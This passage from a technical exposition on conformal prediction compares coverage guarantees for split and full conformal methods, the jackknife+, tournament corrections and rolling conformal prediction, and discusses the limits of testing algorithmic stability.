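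The limit of 360 assumes an average over all possible bags. The coverage guarantee holds with any number of bags, but only if the calibration pictures stay out of the bagging. Otherwise, with half-size bags, about half of the networks would have trained on any given calibration picture, which would make the threshold too low.

Let $C$ be the conformal set and $A$ the inflated-argmax set. If $C$ isn't empty, both sets contain the top label, so the union adds at most $|A| - 1$ labels to $C$. If $C$ is empty, the union adds $|A|$ labels. On average,

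$$\mathbb{E}|C \cup A| - \mathbb{E}|C| \le \big(\mathbb{E}|A| - 1\big) + \mathbb{P}(C = \varnothing).$$

In the experiment by Soloff and colleagues, the inflated-argmax sets averaged 1.018 labels. With similar networks, the union would add an average of at most 0.018 labels per picture, plus the share of conformal sets that are empty. If 9% were empty, it would add at most 0.108 labels per picture, mostly to pictures that would otherwise get no label.

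The extra labels are therefore a small drawback compared with training hundreds of networks and giving up a sixth of the training data. The union also avoids the problem that Hegazy and colleagues found with picking the smallest of several valid sets, because it always takes the larger set. But the union's stability guarantee still limits only how often two sets are disjoint.

### Coverage without separate calibration data

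The coverage of split conformal prediction does not depend on stability, because the method calibrates on examples that were not used for training. Stability is useful when every example is used for both training and calibration.

The jackknife builds prediction intervals for numerical outcomes, such as house prices. It trains one model on all the data and $n$ more that each leave out a different example, then records how far each of these $n$ models' predictions is from the true outcome of the example it left out. The interval is the full model's prediction plus or minus a high quantile of these errors. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, show that the jackknife's coverage can be zero. Their example is an algorithm that is always less accurate with $n$ training examples than with $n-1$. The recorded errors come only from the more accurate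 models, so they understate the full model's error.

The jackknife+ also uses the leave-one-out models to predict the new example. Let $\hat\mu_{-i}(x)$ be the prediction of the model trained without example $i$, and let $R_i$ be that model's absolute error on example $i$. The lower end of the interval is the value with rank $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ among the $\hat\mu_{-i}(x) - R_i$, and the upper end is the value with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ among the $\hat\mu_{-i}(x) + R_i$. If the data are exchangeable and the algorithm ignores their order, coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$. Coverage is almost that low for some artificial algorithms, so the guarantee can't be improved without further assumptions.

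*Approximating full conformal prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber, 2026) uses a tournament argument to show that the proof also works for classification. For example, with 99 labelled examples and a new one with its true label, there is a match between each pair. A classifier trained on the other 98 examples computes both nonconformity scores, and the example with the higher score wins. The prediction set leaves out the true label exactly when the new example wins at least 90 of its 99 matches.

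Suppose $s$ of the 100 examples win that often, so each loses at most nine matches. These $s$ examples play one another, and each loses $(s-1)/2$ of those matches on average. So $(s-1)/2 \le 9$, and $s$ is at most 19. Since the examples are exchangeable, the new one is among these $s$ with probability at most 19%, and coverage is at least 81%.

There can be 19 such examples only if the results are circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each of the 19 would beat all 81 examples outside the group and half of the other 18 within it. If the same classifier were used for every match, its scores would put all 100 examples in a single order, and only the top ten could win at least 90 matches, which gives the usual 90% coverage. Stable training makes the classifiers for different matches nearly identical, so circular results become rare and the factor of two disappears. This factor is unrelated to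 the one in the $2\alpha$ bound on contradictions.

For the jackknife+, Barber and colleagues require that leaving out one example moves a new prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\nu$. If the interval is widened by $2\varepsilon$ at each end, its coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - 4\sqrt{\nu}.$$

The square root makes this condition hard to meet. At a 90% target, the result guarantees coverage above 80% only if $\nu$ is below 0.000625, so fewer than one prediction in 1,600 may move. A method that averages the outcomes of the 20 nearest neighbours has $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\nu = 20/n$, so it needs more than 32,000 examples for that guarantee. The bound is pessimistic, since Barber and colleagues usually saw coverage close to the target with far less data.

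### Shortcuts for full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction guarantees coverage without requiring stability, but people often use shortcuts to avoid retraining the model repeatedly. A common shortcut is to train once and then update the model with a single gradient step for each candidate label. The new example then affects the model differently from the training examples, so the scores are no longer exchangeable and the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

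Bhattacharyya and colleagues restore a coverage guarantee with a tournament correction. For each training example $i$, they start from a model trained without it and use the shortcut to add both example $i$ and the new example. They then compare the scores of the two examples, which the model has treated the same way. Coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$ for any learner. If the scores are stable, a slightly enlarged set has coverage of at least $1-\alpha-3\sqrt\nu$.

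The experiments all concern numerical outcomes. In simulated linear regressions with 100 examples, the uncorrected shortcuts worked well with 20 variables, but their coverage fell far below the 90% target as the number of variables approached 100. The corrected versions stayed close to 90%. On diabetes records, where the shortcuts already worked, the correction made little difference. For a shortcut that rounds the candidate outcomes to a grid, the correction raised coverage from 88.8% to 90.1% and made the intervals about 2% longer.

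The correction typically multiplies the computation by $n$, which would mean training 60,000 networks for the clothing pictures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest leaving out larger groups of examples to reduce the computation, but they haven't developed this method yet.

Lee and Zhang (2025) need to train only one model in *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*. They compute the model's errors on its training data, which are normally smaller than its errors on new data, and add to each a correction for how much training on the new example as well could have changed it. If the correction is large enough, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. For models that minimise a convex loss with a suitable penalty, the correction shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

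The correction for neural networks is much less useful. It includes the product of $1 + \eta\varphi_i$ over all the training examples, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varphi_i$ describes how sharply the loss curves. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\varphi_i = 1$ and 60,000 examples, this product is about $10^{26}$, so the interval would include every possible outcome. Lee and Zhang found that networks are far more stable than this factor implies and suggest using the formula for convex losses anyway. That may work well, but the theorem would no longer guarantee coverage.

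Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, use the versions of a model that appear during training. Each example first serves as a calibration example for the current version and then helps to train the next one. The method compares a new input with every earlier example, each time using the version of the model for which that example served as calibration. The coverage guarantee is again $1-2\alpha$, and they prove that the factor of two is unavoidable in general.

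Their stability condition is about rankings, which suits classification. After the first $m$ examples, later versions of the model must mostly agree with a fixed reference on which of two new examples has the higher nonconformity score. If they disagree with it in a share $\nu$ of comparisons on average, coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha\,\frac{n+1}{n-m+2} - 2\sqrt\nu.$$

With 60,000 examples, a 90% target and a model that settles down after 6,000, this gives 88.9% minus $2\sqrt\nu$.

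| Method | Guaranteed coverage for any learner | With sufficiently stable training | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | $1-\alpha$ | $1-\alpha$ | 1 |
| Full conformal | $1-\alpha$ | $1-\alpha$ | One per candidate label and new input |
| Jackknife | None | Close to $1-\alpha$ | $n+1$ |
| Jackknife+ | $1-2\alpha$ | Close to $1-\alpha$ | $n$ |
| Tournament correction | $1-2\alpha$ | Close to $1-\alpha$ | About $n$ times the shortcut |
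| Lee and Zhang's correction | None | $1-\alpha$ | 1 |
| Rolling conformal | $1-2\alpha$ | Close to $1-\alpha$ | 1, keeping its earlier versions |

### Coverage for the data set at hand

The guarantees in the table hold on average over possible data sets. Training-conditional coverage is the coverage on new inputs for the one data set a user has. For split conformal prediction, this is the realized coverage described earlier, which varies only moderately for any classifier.

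Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ can do much worse. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2025) describes a counterexample from Bian and Barber (2023) in which sets with a 90% target almost always miss the outcome for about one data set in ten. Average coverage can still be 90%, because the sets can almost always contain the outcome for the other nine.

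Liang and Barber proved that stable training rules this out in large samples. They require stability when $m$ examples are added or removed, instead of one, because the proof uses $m$ imaginary test examples to measure the coverage of a given data set. The jackknife+ needs stable predictions for inputs outside the training data, which bagging provides. Full conformal prediction needs stable predictions for inputs in the training data.

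However, the theorem is of little use at ordinary sample sizes. With 60,000 examples, $m = 1{,}000$ and predictions between 0 and 1, the sampling term alone adds 11.6 percentage points to the permitted miss rate for a bound that holds with 85% confidence or less. The stability term adds more than 100 points, even with half-size bags, an average over all possible bags and intervals widened by 0.1 at each end.

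*Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (Amann, 2025) also studies the large-sample limit. If the nonconformity score is the error on a new example and the algorithm is stable, full conformal prediction, the jackknife and the jackknife+ all have the same training-conditional guarantees. Someone with a stable algorithm and plenty of data can therefore use whichever of the three takes the least computation.

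### Checking stability or building it in

A serious objection to all of these results is that users can rarely verify that their learning algorithm is stable. Nearest-neighbour methods and ridge regression have proofs of stability, but most modern algorithms are too complicated to analyse. The alternative is a black-box test, in which the user runs the algorithm on various data sets and examines only the results. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved the first general limits on such tests. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended these limits to finite sets of labels and limited computation.

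Suppose a test should certify that leaving out one example moves a new prediction substantially at most 5% of the time, and should wrongly certify an unstable algorithm with probability at most 5%. The obvious approach is to take $k$ separate full-size data sets, train on each with and without one example, and compare the two predictions for a new input. If leaving out an example moved the prediction substantially 5% of the time, all $k$ comparisons would show no substantial change with probability $0.95^k$, which falls below 5% only when $k$ reaches 59.

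Luo and Barber proved that no test valid for every algorithm and every data distribution can do much better. With enough data and computation for one full-size training run, even a perfectly stable algorithm has at most about a 5.3% chance of passing. With ten times as much data and computation, the limit is 8.4%. Reliably certifying a classifier trained on 60,000 pictures would take about 3.5 million pictures, though the theorem allows many of them to be unlabelled.

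An algorithm may behave well except when its training data contain one particular picture. A test can't rule this out without trying that picture, so with limited data it would have to search through all possible pictures. A search like this is feasible when each input is a set of answers to a few yes-or-no questions, but not when it is a photograph.

Despite these limits, the earlier leave-one-out experiments, which removed 500 pictures and retrained, estimate how stable the classifier is for that data set and those test inputs. They can't certify the algorithm's stability on new data sets, which the coverage theorems require. Luo and Barber mention weaker, data-specific notions of stability as a possible way forward.

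Bagging avoids the need for a test, because Soloff and colleagues proved that it makes any algorithm with bounded outputs stable. Luo and Barber acknowledge this but point out that training on subsamples wastes some of the information in the data. The guaranteed stability is also too weak to improve the coverage guarantees much.

For predictions between 0 and 1, half-size bags and $n$ examples, the ideal bound is $\nu = 1/(4\varepsilon^2(n-1))$, which is about 0.0004 with 60,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At a 90% target, the jackknife+ guarantees 80% coverage for any learner. This bound raises the guarantee to 82%, but only after widening the interval by 0.2 at each end. With the same widening, a guarantee of 88% requires about a million examples.
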